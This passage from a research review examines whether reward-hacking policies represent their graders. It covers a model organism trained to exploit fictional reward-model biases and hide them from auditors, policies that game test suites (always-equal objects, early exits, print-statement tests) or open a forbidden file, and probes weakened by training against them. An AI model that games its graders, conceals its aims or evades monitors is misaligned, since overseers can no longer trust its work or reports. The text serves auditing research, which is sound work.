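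In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call ambiguity about the reward harmless for a given purpose if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result for that purpose. By that standard, an unknown constant added to the reward of every answer to a prompt is harmless for training a policy, because the policy only chooses among answers to the same prompt.

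Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt can distort the hacking index, which compares answers to different prompts. Suppose the labeled over-refusals are all responses to innocent questions that mention drugs or weapons. A reconstruction could add 3 points to every answer to such questions without changing its loss. A feature for the topic might then contribute 3 points on the hacked answers and almost nothing on the random ones, so the test would flag it. Computing the index from differences between answers to the same prompt would cancel the constant.

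The proof that the score is unique also doesn't show that the features are, because feature labels describe how one particular network computes the score. Multiplying the hidden state by any invertible matrix A, and the head by the inverse of A transposed, leaves every score the same, but an SAE trained on the new hidden states could learn a different dictionary.

The proof also needs every possible answer to appear in the comparisons. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a more general theorem for policies that act in several steps. In that setting, behavior does not determine the reward in states the optimal policy never visits. Potential shaping, which adds Φ(current state) − Φ(next state) to the reward at each step, also leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Over a complete answer those terms cancel except for Φ(prompt), so for a network that scores whole answers,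 shaping is the per-prompt constant again. The unvisited states matter more, because a language model gives almost any text a tiny probability, but 50,000 pairs contain only the likely answers, and the reconstruction is a guess about the rest.

### Cues that occur together

When data is limited, cues that tend to occur together also create ambiguity. If the trained policy's answers are nearly always longer and contain more caveats, a reward for length and a reward for caveats fit the data almost equally well. The same ambiguity arises when the original reward model is trained on human choices.

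Joselowitz and colleagues found in practice that several rewards could fit the same data. They saved the reconstructed reward after each of 60 passes through the data, and eight of the versions classified toxic text about equally well. Some gave large penalties to toxic sentences, while others mainly gave high scores to harmless ones. The researchers regard this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the task, but it is a problem for an auditor who wants to know which reward the policy was trained on, since the auditor would have to choose by personal preference. A later method, *Learning from Failures* (2025), is meant to narrow the options by giving more weight to pairs that the reconstruction gets wrong or is unsure about.

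Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimate a distribution of possible rewards instead of a single one. They give each text feature a weight with a mean and a variance, and update both over five rounds of data. The distribution narrowed every round. They also trained policies on the average reward from each round. The policy trained on the first round's reward learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic and breaking off mid-sentence. Policies trained on later rounds' rewards wrote fluent, relevant text, and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. So a badly identified reward can cause reward hacking when someone reuses it, which is a risk for repairs like those in *IR³*.

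The distribution can narrow even when the ambiguity remains. Bou and colleagues approximate it as if the weights were independent, which hides the uncertainty about cues that occur together. Suppose length and caveats always increase by the same amount, so the data reveal only the sum of their weights. If each weight has a starting variance of 1 and the data measure the sum with a precision of 99, the true variance of each weight is still about 0.50, because one can go up as the other goes down. The independent approximation gives 0.01. More data of the same kind would push the approximate variance toward zero but leave the true variance at about 0.50. Separating the two weights requires answers that contain one cue without the other.

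## A model trained to exploit reward-model biases

A reward reconstructed from behavior doesn't show whether the policy itself represents what its grader favors. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) studied that question by building a model organism, a model deliberately given a known flaw. The flaw was a general tendency to do whatever reward models score highly, even when users would dislike it. They then asked other researchers to find it.

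### Fifty-two fictional biases

The team at Anthropic invented 52 biases and an Oxford study that supposedly found them in real reward models. According to the study, reward models favor recipes with chocolate, Python variables in camelCase, and chemical elements followed by their atomic numbers. They also penalize advice to see a doctor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 522,670 documents set in this fictional world, including paper abstracts, company memos and food blogs. Training on these documents raised the average probability that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave to the correct answers on multiple-choice questions about the study from 42% to 90%.

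The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and held out the other five. For the supervised stage, they instructed the model to maximize its reward-model score and let it plan in a hidden scratchpad. They deleted the instruction and the scratchpad, dropped every example where a held-out bias could have applied, and fine-tuned the model on the remaining 74,177 answers. During reinforcement learning, which followed, Claude 3.6 Sonnet checked each answer for the trained biases and a program awarded points for them. One of the 47 biases was that reward models supposedly give lower scores to answers that admit to reward-model flaws. Such answers received a large penalty, so the model also learned to hide what it was doing.

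The table gives the percentage of answers that exploited a bias, among those where it could apply. The starting rates are above zero because some ordinary recipes contain chocolate.

| Stage | 47 trained biases | 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23 | 17 |
| After the documents | 21 | 20 |
| After supervised training | 33 | 34 |
| After reinforcement learning | 37 | 45 |

The rate at which the model applied the held-out biases rose by 28 points, although training never deliberately rewarded them. It rose by only three points in a version that skipped the documents, so the effect depends on training on them. A manual check found a few supervised examples that applied held-out biases by mistake, but the rate also rose in a version with no supervised stage, so those examples can't be the whole cause. With only five held-out biases, one or two can dominate the average, though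 holding out two other sets of biases gave similar results.

This result could mean that the model learned to do what reward models favor, or that it learned the behaviors listed in the Oxford study, which requires no general concept of a grader. Marks and colleagues' second test can distinguish these explanations. They showed the model several news articles, one of which described a *new* reward-model bias, such as a preference for code blocks, and asked about a different article. They repeated this with the same preferences attributed to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers and language learners. Over training, the gap between reward models and the other groups grew by 11 percentage points.

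That supports the broader aim, but not cleanly, because the gap also grew in the version that had never read the documents, though by less on average. Marks and colleagues don't know why.

### What the auditing teams found

Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to trace the model's strange habit of ending poems with a rhyme about the poem itself to reward-model biases, and list more than 90% of the biases. Three teams also received training data, in which one document in 10,000 was about the fictional study.

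| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Found the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, SAEs | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights, data, no SAEs | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Conversation only | 70+ | No |

The hours for the successful teams run until they discovered the fictional study.

Team 1's only active member entered the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors." and looked through the features active on its final full stop. After almost 200 features, one turned up whose strongest examples in the training data were documents about reward-model biases. (On the word "behaviors", a similar feature ranked sixth in a later SAE.)

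Team 2 started from a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject to act on a trained habit, such as recommending a film. They examined features with similar directions, and through one of these they found leftover scratchpad tags in the training data. Starting the model's reply with such a tag revealed other odd habits. When they put all the habits into one prompt, the eighth most active feature was again about reward-model biases.

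Team 3 also started the model's replies for it and noticed mentions of reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for those words when it found the relevant documents through a fictional name that recurred in them.

Team 1 worked quickly with an SAE, but Marks and colleagues found a much simpler method that would also have worked. They gave Team 1's sentence to a small text-embedding model, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, and one of the fictional documents came 20th. The embedding model had no access to the audited model, so finding the documents this way reveals nothing about what the audited model represents. The SAE feature might likewise have responded only to talk about AI behavior.

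Features that activate on *examples* of the habits are better evidence. After the game, the researchers trained an SAE with a million features on the model's middle layer. A feature for reward-model biases was the 18th most active on an answer about wedding rings that gave gold's atomic number. The answer doesn't mention AI, and embedding searches usually fail on examples like that. Training had somehow connected the habit to the documents that describe it.

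The researchers concluded that SAEs can in principle help with audits, but that it would take more blind tests to know whether SAEs help in practice. A colleague who tried an earlier version of the game, with the same access as Teams 1 and 2, failed to find the cause in nine hours.

### Features that stay on whenever the assistant speaks

In chat-formatted text, a special token marks the start of the assistant's turn. Marks and colleagues found 83 features that were active on this token more than 90% of the time across 100 ordinary questions. Two of them, active 96% and 91% of the time, concerned reward-model biases. An auditor could read through 83 features in an afternoon, but the researchers thought of this search only after noticing one of the two bias features.

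A member of Team 1 later helped trace how such features affect the answers, using a cross-layer transcoder. This is similar to an SAE, but its features replace the computation in the MLP sublayers. In ordinary training text, one feature was active almost exclusively on passages about the Oxford study or its biases. In chat format, it was active on all 100 short prompts tested, whatever their subject. Without the chat formatting, it was active on only one of those prompts, a request for a poem.

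Inhibiting this feature and five related ones made the habits much rarer.

| Habit | Held out? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhyme about the poem itself | Yes | 48% | 12% |
| Advice to call 9-1-1 after a list of law schools | Yes | 42% | 6% |
| Encouragement to vote, after the same list | No | 56% | 0% |

Which habit appears depends on the topic features. In the law-school answer, the bias features combined with law features to produce an abrupt "remember" or "by the way".

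The chocolate bias worked differently. When asked for the best soup ingredient in one word, the model answered "Chocolate", mostly because cooking features promoted the word directly. The bias features contributed only weakly, though suppressing them was enough to change the answer to "vegetables". Training had evidently created a direct link from cooking to chocolate alongside the general route through the bias features. The general route mattered more for the two held-out biases, which training never rewarded directly.

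This is causal evidence for grader representation, the most ambitious of the three senses in which a reward model and a policy can match. It comes from only a few prompts, though, and Marks and colleagues got less consistent results when they amplified and suppressed SAE features. The bias features had large effects, but amplifying them made some habits *less* likely.

### The Llama replication

Anthropic did not release the Haiku model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it from Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* and published the weights and data. They used the same documents but replaced reinforcement learning with DPO, training on pairs of answers in which one exploited many biases and the other few. A second round of DPO taught the model to conceal its aim when questioned.

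DPO increased exploitation of both the trained and the held-out biases. Supervised training alone increased exploitation of only the trained biases and reduced it for the held-out ones. In the new-bias test, Llama followed new preferences only slightly more when the article attributed them to reward models, and the error margins largely overlapped.

The replication was also less likely to reveal the biases it exploited. The original Haiku model mentioned reward-model biases in 1.2% of conversations when it wrote the user's side as well, and in 11.4% of completions of a passage about the assistant. After the second round of DPO, Llama almost never mentioned them under either method. An automated interrogator that adapted its questions over three turns also failed to elicit them, even when given the biases.

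Sheshadri and colleagues then applied a public SAE trained on the original Llama, which had never processed the fictional documents. They found that feature 30277, one of the 20 most active on the assistant's token, was active where the model quoted a country's population, added a needless decimal place, recommended films or encouraged voting. It was also active on passages about the Oxford study. They take this as a sign that one mechanism underlies all these habits.

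The feature is a weaker candidate than the ones in Haiku. In the original Llama it responds to chemistry terms and other technical text, including machine learning text, so some of its activity may come from the numbers and jargon in the biased answers. Sheshadri and colleagues neither ran the original Llama on the same answers as a control nor ablated the feature.

### Features for concealment

James Hoffend, an independent researcher, used the released Llama to look for features of concealment. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* compares 3,573 pairs of answers to the same prompts, in which one answer hides the aim and the other admits it. Hoffend averaged the layer-50 activations over each answer and encoded the average with an SAE. Of the 65,536 features tested, 43 differed in activity between the two kinds of answer after correction for multiple testing.

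The post describes all 43 as more active in concealing answers, but the published code counts differences in either direction. Feature 4028, one of the five the post lists as significant, also misses the stated threshold.

Feature 53054 responds to openings such as "That's an excellent question", and feature 6725 responds to stock phrases such as "As an AI language model". Evasive answers happen to use both kinds of wording, so a phrase counter might separate many of the same pairs as these two features do.

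In *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, Hoffend then measured four features at each stage of training. A positive number below means the feature is more active on concealing answers. The first column comes from the earlier post.

| Feature | Original Llama | After documents | After exploitation training | After concealment training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
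| 33404 | about 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 53054 | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725 | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 57634 | 0.0283 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

Hoffend concludes that the deflection features, 53054 and 6725, emerge only after concealment training. That fits 6725, but 53054 already showed half its final difference in the original Llama, before this training, so the difference disappeared and came back. The same is true of 57634. The answer pairs also come from the concealment training data, so the last column could partly reflect familiarity with those answers, which testing on new pairs would settle.

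The third column shows that learning to exploit the biases did not produce these deflection signals, so an auditor who searches for signs of concealment could miss a policy that exploits its reward model without hiding it.

### Does Llama favor reward models' preferences?

Hoffend also told the model directly that reward models, peer reviewers or general readers preferred a certain style, such as bullet points or hedged language. The test covered five preferences and three questions, with 50 samples for each combination, giving 750 answers per group. The answers matched the stated preference 80.0% of the time for both reward models and peer reviewers, and 78.4% for general readers.

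This does not clearly contradict the 11-point gap in Haiku, because the scoring was too crude to support Hoffend's estimate that the test could detect a gap of four or five points. An answer counted as mentioning a historical figure if it contained the digits "18" anywhere, so a recipe that mentioned 180 degrees would pass. More than three line breaks counted as bullet points. The test had no condition without a stated preference, so nobody knows how many answers would have passed anyway. Two groups scored exactly 600 out of 750, which is what would happen if every answer passed the same four of the five checks and failed the fifth.

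The published code also sends the prompts as plain text, without chat formatting. In Haiku, the main bias feature was almost always inactive without that formatting. If Llama is similar, omitting it turned off the mechanism the test was meant to detect, although the prompts' mentions of reward models might have turned it back on. A direct request is also a poor test for favoritism, since an assistant should follow a reader's stated wishes too.

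Hoffend's result is weak evidence against a special response to reward models and almost no evidence about Haiku. It agrees with Sheshadri and colleagues' own test of Llama, which was closer to the original design. The results differ mainly between the two models. Both generalized from their training to held-out biases from the Oxford study, but only Haiku clearly generalized to new ones. Llama may have learned to follow the study's list more than to respond to reward models in general.

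### A grader that existed only on paper

Neither policy discovered its grader's preferences by trial and error. Marks and colleagues left real reward models out of the training because they penalize answers that exploit these biases, such as soup recipes with chocolate, so a policy optimized against one would have learned to avoid such answers. The list of biases came from documents, and the aim of maximizing the score came from an instruction that the researchers later deleted. The experiments therefore show that a policy can represent a grader's preferences and act on them, but not that ordinary training produces such a policy.

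The documents also made the features much easier to label, because the text that activated them named reward models and described their biases. By contrast, Bhaskar and colleagues' policies learned to write "absolutely" from a bonus that no document mentioned. If one of those policies had a feature for what its grader rewards, the training data might contain no passage that would help identify it.

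## What activations show in policies that game their graders

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy receives scores but no documents about its grader, so anything it represents about the grader has to develop from which answers earn reward. Three studies from 2026 look for such representations in policies that learned to game their graders this way. In all three, the grader is a program, which has no activations and therefore no learned features to compare with the policy's.

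### Fooling a test suite

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open coding model, on competition problems. The grader ran an incomplete set of tests and returned the share that passed. A solution could exploit it by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, exiting before a test could fail, or adding a configuration file that changes how the tests run. The model saw only the problem statement. The researchers counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on this grader and below 0.1 on the full set of tests.

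By the end of training, the policy's pass rate was 86% with the flawed grader and 12% with the complete tests, down from a peak of 49% near step 100. About 65% of its solutions were hacks.

The researchers tracked how well the policy could judge whether a solution is correct, predict whether the grader will accept it, and explain how a wrong solution could get accepted. At each checkpoint, they showed the policy the same finished solutions and asked one question per ability. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored its replies from 0 to 5.

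To find a direction for each ability, the researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the policy began its reply. Each direction is the difference between the mean state before replies that scored 4 or 5 and the mean state before replies that scored 0 or 1. They fitted the directions once, at step 200, and applied them to every other checkpoint. The table shows the training step at which each ability appeared.

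| Ability | In the activations | In the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting the grader | 43 | 47 |
| Explaining an exploit | 96 | 103 |

Sustained hacking, meaning a rate of at least 25% at two evaluations in a row, began at step 164. The activations crossed their threshold only four to seven steps before the replies crossed theirs, and that gap means little because it depends on where one sets each threshold. The gap between the activations crossing their threshold and the start of sustained hacking is much larger.

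The directions separated high-scoring from low-scoring replies on unseen examples, with values of 0.86, 0.90 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. They still reached 0.81 to 0.86 on kinds of exploit that weren't used to fit them, so they don't just detect one pattern in the code.

### What the judges scored

The judges scored how clear and specific each reply was, not whether it was right, so a policy could get full marks for judging correctness by confidently explaining why a hack was a correct solution. At step 40, after the ability to judge correctness had supposedly appeared, the policy's reasoning treated 82% of a fixed set of hacks as correct and acknowledged 11% as wrong. By step 200, it treated 14% as correct and acknowledged 74% as wrong. The early rise in scores therefore shows that the policy had begun to give clear verdicts, which became accurate later.

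A detailed but false prediction about the grader scores well, so the activation direction that best separates high-scoring replies from low-scoring ones may track how specific a reply is rather than what the grader accepts.

A high score for explaining an exploit is harder to get by accident, because the explanation has to give a specific mechanism. Beigi and colleagues' main measure is a joint score, the share of the fixed hacks on which the policy scored at least 4 for all three abilities. The joint score is more convincing than the separate scores because a policy is unlikely to explain the trick without recognizing that the solution fails the task and passes the tests.

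The questions are also explicitly about how a wrong solution could get past a limited evaluator. The hidden states at the end of each question therefore show what the policy represents when asked about the grader, which may differ from what it represents while writing code.

### Forecasting hacks

The joint score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. Beigi and colleagues also grouped 200 earlier checkpoints by their current hack rate and joint score, then measured the hack rate 20 steps later.

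| Current hack rate | Low joint score | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| In between | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

Checkpoints that rarely hacked but had a high joint score later hacked more than checkpoints that already hacked 15–30% of the time but had a low joint score. This is useful for monitoring, but the comparison doesn't control for training step, so some of the joint score's predictive power could come from its correlating with how far training had progressed.

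The ability to fool the grader also doesn't determine how often a policy does it. Among the Qwen models, the joint score rose with size from 0.10 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.78 at 14 billion, and the hack rate rose from 8% to 65%. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model had the highest joint score, 0.82, and a hack rate of only 48%.

### Changing the grader

The researchers copied the policy at step 180, when it hacked about 40% of the time, and continued training the copies with different graders. Three of these graders each blocked two of the exploits, leaving one available. Within 60 steps, the remaining exploit accounted for 85–91% of all hacks, whichever one it was. The policy's explanations of that exploit improved 12 to 17 steps before its use increased.

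If the policy already used all three exploits occasionally, reweighting its answers could produce this shift. But reweighting doesn't as easily account for the explanations improving first.

With the complete tests as the grader, the hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, while the joint score stayed at about 0.73. After 80 steps the researchers brought back the flawed grader, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Correct rewards evidently stopped the policy from hacking without making it forget how to hack.

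Random rewards, by contrast, brought the joint score down from 0.74 to about 0.15, roughly the level of an honest policy. Beigi and colleagues take this as a sign that the ability depends on a consistent reward. A general loss of skill could also lower the score, and measuring coding accuracy in that copy would help tell the two explanations apart. All these results come from the policy's replies, so they don't show whether the activation directions changed in the same way.

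### Removing the directions

Ablating the three directions together lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than ablating random directions, directions fitted to shuffled labels, or a direction for coding success. On coding problems without the flawed grader, ablating the three directions lowered accuracy only from 61% to 59%, while ablating the coding-success direction lowered it to 44%.

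The ablation increased ordinary failures and did not turn hacks into correct solutions. The policy also wrote fewer solutions that passed the flawed tests and some of the complete tests. The directions therefore seem to help the policy pass the flawed tests both honestly and by cheating, as would be expected if they represent what the grader accepts.

This is the closest evidence so far that a policy can learn to represent its grader from reward alone. Marks and colleagues had stronger evidence of a mechanism, but their Haiku model had been trained on documents describing its grader's preferences. Here the ablation changed the solutions the policy wrote, so the directions affect its behavior outside the question-and-answer setting in which the researchers found them. It is less certain what the directions represent, because the labels reward specific replies whether or not they are accurate.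 Fitting a direction to the grader's actual decisions, and testing it while the policy writes code, would give clearer evidence of whether the policy represents its grader.

### A shortcut direction from before training

A policy may also hack by using a concept that its starting model already had. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B on LeetCode problems. The grader gave 0.5 points for code that compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The policy could overwrite the function that ran the tests, though no prompt suggested doing so.

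Both models tried this from the start, but at first they wrote new tests that their own solutions failed. After about ten steps they mostly went back to solving the problems, usually without success. From about step 25 they replaced the tests with print statements, which can't fail, and hacking became their main strategy. This happened with all five random seeds, and it happened sooner when Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count toward each update. That suggests the models returned to hacking because they got too little reward from correct solutions.

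The researchers wrote 80 pairs of sentences for each of three concepts: taking shortcuts, deceiving, and knowing that one is being evaluated. None of the sentences was about code. In one shortcut pair, one sentence describes closing support tickets without fixing anything, because the metric counts closed tickets, and the other describes fixing the underlying problem. The direction for each concept is the average difference between the two kinds of sentence in their activations in the middle-to-late layers.

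The shortcut direction separated hacks from other answers with a score of 0.97. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored 0.51 to 0.57, close to guessing. Deception and evaluation awareness tracked hacking less consistently, so Wu and Tang suggest that the models represent hacking mainly as opportunism. But "shortcut" may be too mild a label, because their shortcut sentences are about gaming a metric or an evaluator, and the contrast in them is almost the definition of reward hacking.

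Training barely changed the direction. When Wu and Tang refitted it afterward, its cosine similarity with the original was at least 0.99. The starting models' activations already distinguished gaming a metric from doing the job, and training increased how often the models wrote text that activates this direction. These results don't require the policy to have learned anything new about its grader. A hacked answer also contains a rewritten test function, which a text search would find, so the high separation between hacked and other answers doesn't show that the activations reveal a plan to hack.

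Wu and Tang also removed the positive part of the shortcut direction whenever the policy wrote answers during training. Phi still hacked 72.3% of the time after training, compared with 99.9% without the intervention, and Llama hacked 53.4% of the time, compared with 78.9%. Policies can evidently learn most of the hacking with this direction suppressed. Beigi and colleagues ablated their directions in a policy that had already learned to hack, so it had no chance to adapt.

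### Turning the score into a penalty

It worked better to use the shortcut score to reduce the reward. If an answer's score is z standard deviations above the average for its prompt, Wu and Tang multiply its reward by

1 − α·σ(z).

Answers with below-average scores keep their full reward. A successful hack with z = 1 would normally earn 3.5 points. At α = 1 it still earns 0.94, more than the 0.5 for an honest attempt that compiles but fails. At α = 2 it earns −1.62. Phi's hack rate was 84.0% at α = 1 and 24.9% at α = 2, and the switch from a positive to a negative reward probably explains much of the difference.

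The description of the method contains an error or omits a step. As described, the method takes the hidden state from the last token of the *prompt*. That state is the same for every answer to the prompt, so no answer could score above average. The hidden state presumably came from the answer.

A penalty based on a judge model's suspicions reduced Phi's hack rate almost as far, to 31.6%. This supports the shortcut score as a detector of hacks, but it is weak evidence that the direction causes them, because lowering the reward for hacks should discourage them whatever method detects them.

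### What a probe reads after training against it

Another problem with training against an internal score is that the policy could lower the score without changing its behavior. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tested what probes could still read after such training. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines numbers to reach a target, and used a program to check the answers. The target was also in a file that the policy was told not to open.

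Ordinary training raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Subtracting a score based on an internal direction for hacking nearly eliminated this behavior, and the policy then solved 96–98% of the puzzles honestly. Subtracting a score based on a random direction had no such effect.

Training can lower a probe's score by making the policy less likely to write high-scoring answers or by changing the hidden states the policy computes for the same answers. If researchers treat the score as a constant when they compute gradients, training can't directly optimize the hidden states to lower the score.

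Fel and colleagues compared both versions on transcripts written by the original model. The original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, close to chance, when gradients passed through the score, but was 87–90% when the score was held fixed. A newly fitted linear probe reached 97–98% in every case, so the policies still represented the prohibited action even where the original probe had failed.

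A direction can also move while the original probe remains useful. In one experiment, the average difference between harmful and safe answers in Mistral 7B's activations rotated by about 50 degrees, but the original probe still scored 0.84, compared with 0.87 without a harmfulness penalty. When comparing a policy before and after training, we therefore can't assume that the old probe has stopped working because a direction rotated, or that a concept has disappeared because a probe failed.

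Fel and colleagues found a similar result for sycophancy. OLMo 3 7B becomes more sycophantic during DPO, although a judge model labeled fewer than 1% of the training answers as sycophantic. When the researchers penalized the influence of a sycophancy direction on the model's preference between the two answers in each pair, sycophancy stayed near its level before DPO and the model kept most of its other gains. The model could represent agreement with the user without becoming more inclined to agree, since the original probe's score fell only from 0.981 to 0.931 and a new probe separated the examples perfectly.

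### When the signal appears in an answer

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) used SAEs to track a reward-hacking signal token by token. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3 7B on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that game an evaluation method described in the prompt. They also trained control models on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and other models on mixtures of the two datasets.

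The researchers trained SAEs with 8,000 features on each model's last four layers. They compressed the feature activations into fewer dimensions and trained a classifier to distinguish the pure hacking model from the control. They then averaged the classifier's output over tokens and layers to get one probability per answer. The table uses F1 to compare the resulting decisions with GPT-4o's labels. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are hacks with the share of hacks that are flagged.

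| Hacking examples in training | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how common hacks were. If 80% of a model's answers were hacks, flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.89.

The classifier may also have learned to recognize the style of the two datasets. Its output rose with the share of hacking examples, but a detector of School of Reward Hacks prose would show the same rise, because the mixed models learned from the same two datasets. Compressing the SAE activations blends the features, so one can't tell from their labels what the classifier used.

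The timing of the signal depended on the model. When the models reasoned before answering, the signal in Llama was strongest early and then declined, while in Qwen it grew toward the end. In Falcon it rose late when the training data contained few hacking examples and was steadier when the data contained many. These patterns were similar for reasoning lengths from 64 to 512 tokens. Wilhelm and colleagues argue that such signals could give an early warning, but the F1 scores in the table were calculated from complete answers, so they don't measure how accurate a warning would be halfway through an answer.

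### Sycophancy during reasoning

Learned reward models favor agreement with the user, as Fein and colleagues found in all five they studied. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, studied this agreement in Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a suggestion from the user or an authority figure. On questions that Qwen had answered correctly, it switched to an authority's wrong suggestion 84% of the time when it answered directly and 21% of the time when it reasoned first.

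For an SAE analysis, the researchers searched Neuronpedia, a public database of feature labels, for "sycophantic" and tracked the matching features during the reasoning. For each model, they used 50 answers in which reasoning removed sycophancy and 50 in which reasoning kept or introduced it. When reasoning removed sycophancy, the features' activity fell sharply in the first half of the reasoning. In the other answers, the activity persisted and sometimes increased toward the end.

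A separate method, the Tuned Lens, predicts the next token from hidden states in intermediate layers. It showed a similar pattern, with the model's preference moving toward or away from the suggested answer as it reasoned. The reasoning text rarely revealed the correction, since in most corrected answers the model neither explicitly rejected the suggestion nor gave it extra attention.

The SAE features match sycophancy only loosely. Some have fitting labels, such as "people pleasing" and "insincerity or flattery", but others are labelled "Democratic", "fans" and "cultural". The method uses 50 features per model, but the published tables list between 20 and 33. Feng and colleagues describe this analysis as illustrative and rely mainly on the Tuned Lens. They did not ablate the features, so the activity may reflect discussion of the suggestion rather than a tendency to follow it.

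Feng and colleagues did not compare the models with versions from before preference training, so the features could predate any reward for agreement. They also examined only the policies. Other researchers have decomposed several reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2, which would make it possible to track the same features in both the policies and the reward models.

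## Direct comparison of reward-model features with policy features

Some researchers have decomposed reward models and others have tracked features in policies, but searches of arXiv on December 5, 2026 found no study that looks for features shared by a reward model and the policy trained against it. The searches did not fully cover blogs and forums, where Riggs and Brinkmann published their work, so an informal attempt may exist. *IR³* has a similar aim, but it decomposes a third network. Methods for a direct comparison already exist, since researchers developed them to compare language models with one another.

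### Matching by direction or by activation

The simplest method is to train an SAE on each network and find, for each reward-model feature, the policy feature whose direction has the highest cosine with it. The cosine is 1 if two directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) count a feature as shared between two SAEs if its best cosine is at least 0.7.

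The cosine similarity between a reward-model feature and a policy feature is meaningful only if both networks use the same coordinates. This is roughly true if both were fine-tuned from the same Llama model, but not if they were trained independently, as *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) points out. If the networks' hidden states have different numbers of dimensions, the cosine is undefined.

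Correlating activations avoids this problem. Researchers run both networks on the same text and check which features rise and fall together from token to token. If a reward-model feature has activations of 0, 3, 0 and 2 on four tokens and a policy feature has 0, 6, 0 and 4, their correlation is 1, whatever their directions. But if every bulleted answer in the test text is a recipe, a list feature in one network will also correlate with a cooking feature in the other.

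Researchers can also apply one SAE to both networks, as *SteerRM* did with several reward models. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses a fixed SAE to follow a model through training, because separately trained SAEs number their features arbitrarily. However, the fixed SAE's dictionary has no entry for a feature that appears only after training.

### Crosscoders and the relative decoder norm

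A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both networks, so its features come already matched. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. For a reward model's hidden state h_R and a policy's hidden state h_P at the same token, it computes

f = ReLU(W_R·h_R + W_P·h_P + b),

ĥ_R = D_R·f + c_R and ĥ_P = D_P·f + c_P.

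Each feature has one activation but two directions, one in each network. The lengths of these directions show how much the feature contributes to each network's hidden state. The relative decoder norm expresses this as a share:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢ(policy)‖ / (‖dᵢ(policy)‖ + ‖dᵢ(reward model)‖).

A value near 0.5 means the networks share the feature, a value near 1 means only the policy has it, and a value near 0 means only the reward model has it. Here is an invented example with two-number hidden states.

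| Feature | Direction in reward model | Direction in policy | Relative norm | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulleted list | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Finished answer | (0.95, 0) | (0, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0 |

The policy and the reward model share the list feature, but the finished-answer feature is almost exclusive to the reward model. If these are last-layer states and the reward head is η = (0.8, −0.6), the list feature adds nothing to the score, because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The finished-answer feature adds 0.76 points per unit of activation. Whether the policy shares a feature therefore doesn't determine how much that feature affects the reward.

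The training penalty affects how many features look exclusive to one model. Lindsey and colleagues multiply each activation by the sum of the feature's two direction lengths. If a feature has length 1 in the policy, giving it length 0.1 in the reward model raises the penalty by 0.1 per unit of activation. If the penalty used the combined length, √(1² + 0.1²), the increase would be only about 0.005. The sum therefore pushes weak directions to zero, and an article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread confirms that this encourages exclusive features. The sum penalty can also make shared features look exclusive, so some later crosscoders instead limit how many features can be active.

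Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model from which Anthropic fine-tuned it. Of a million features, between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model, and the researchers could not readily interpret most of these. Nearly all the shared features pointed the same way in both models, but for a few thousand, the two directions had a very low or even negative correlation. The researchers suspect the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in new ways, which is also how a policy might come to exploit a cue it could already detect. They describe all these results as preliminary.

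### Feedback read from a tuned model

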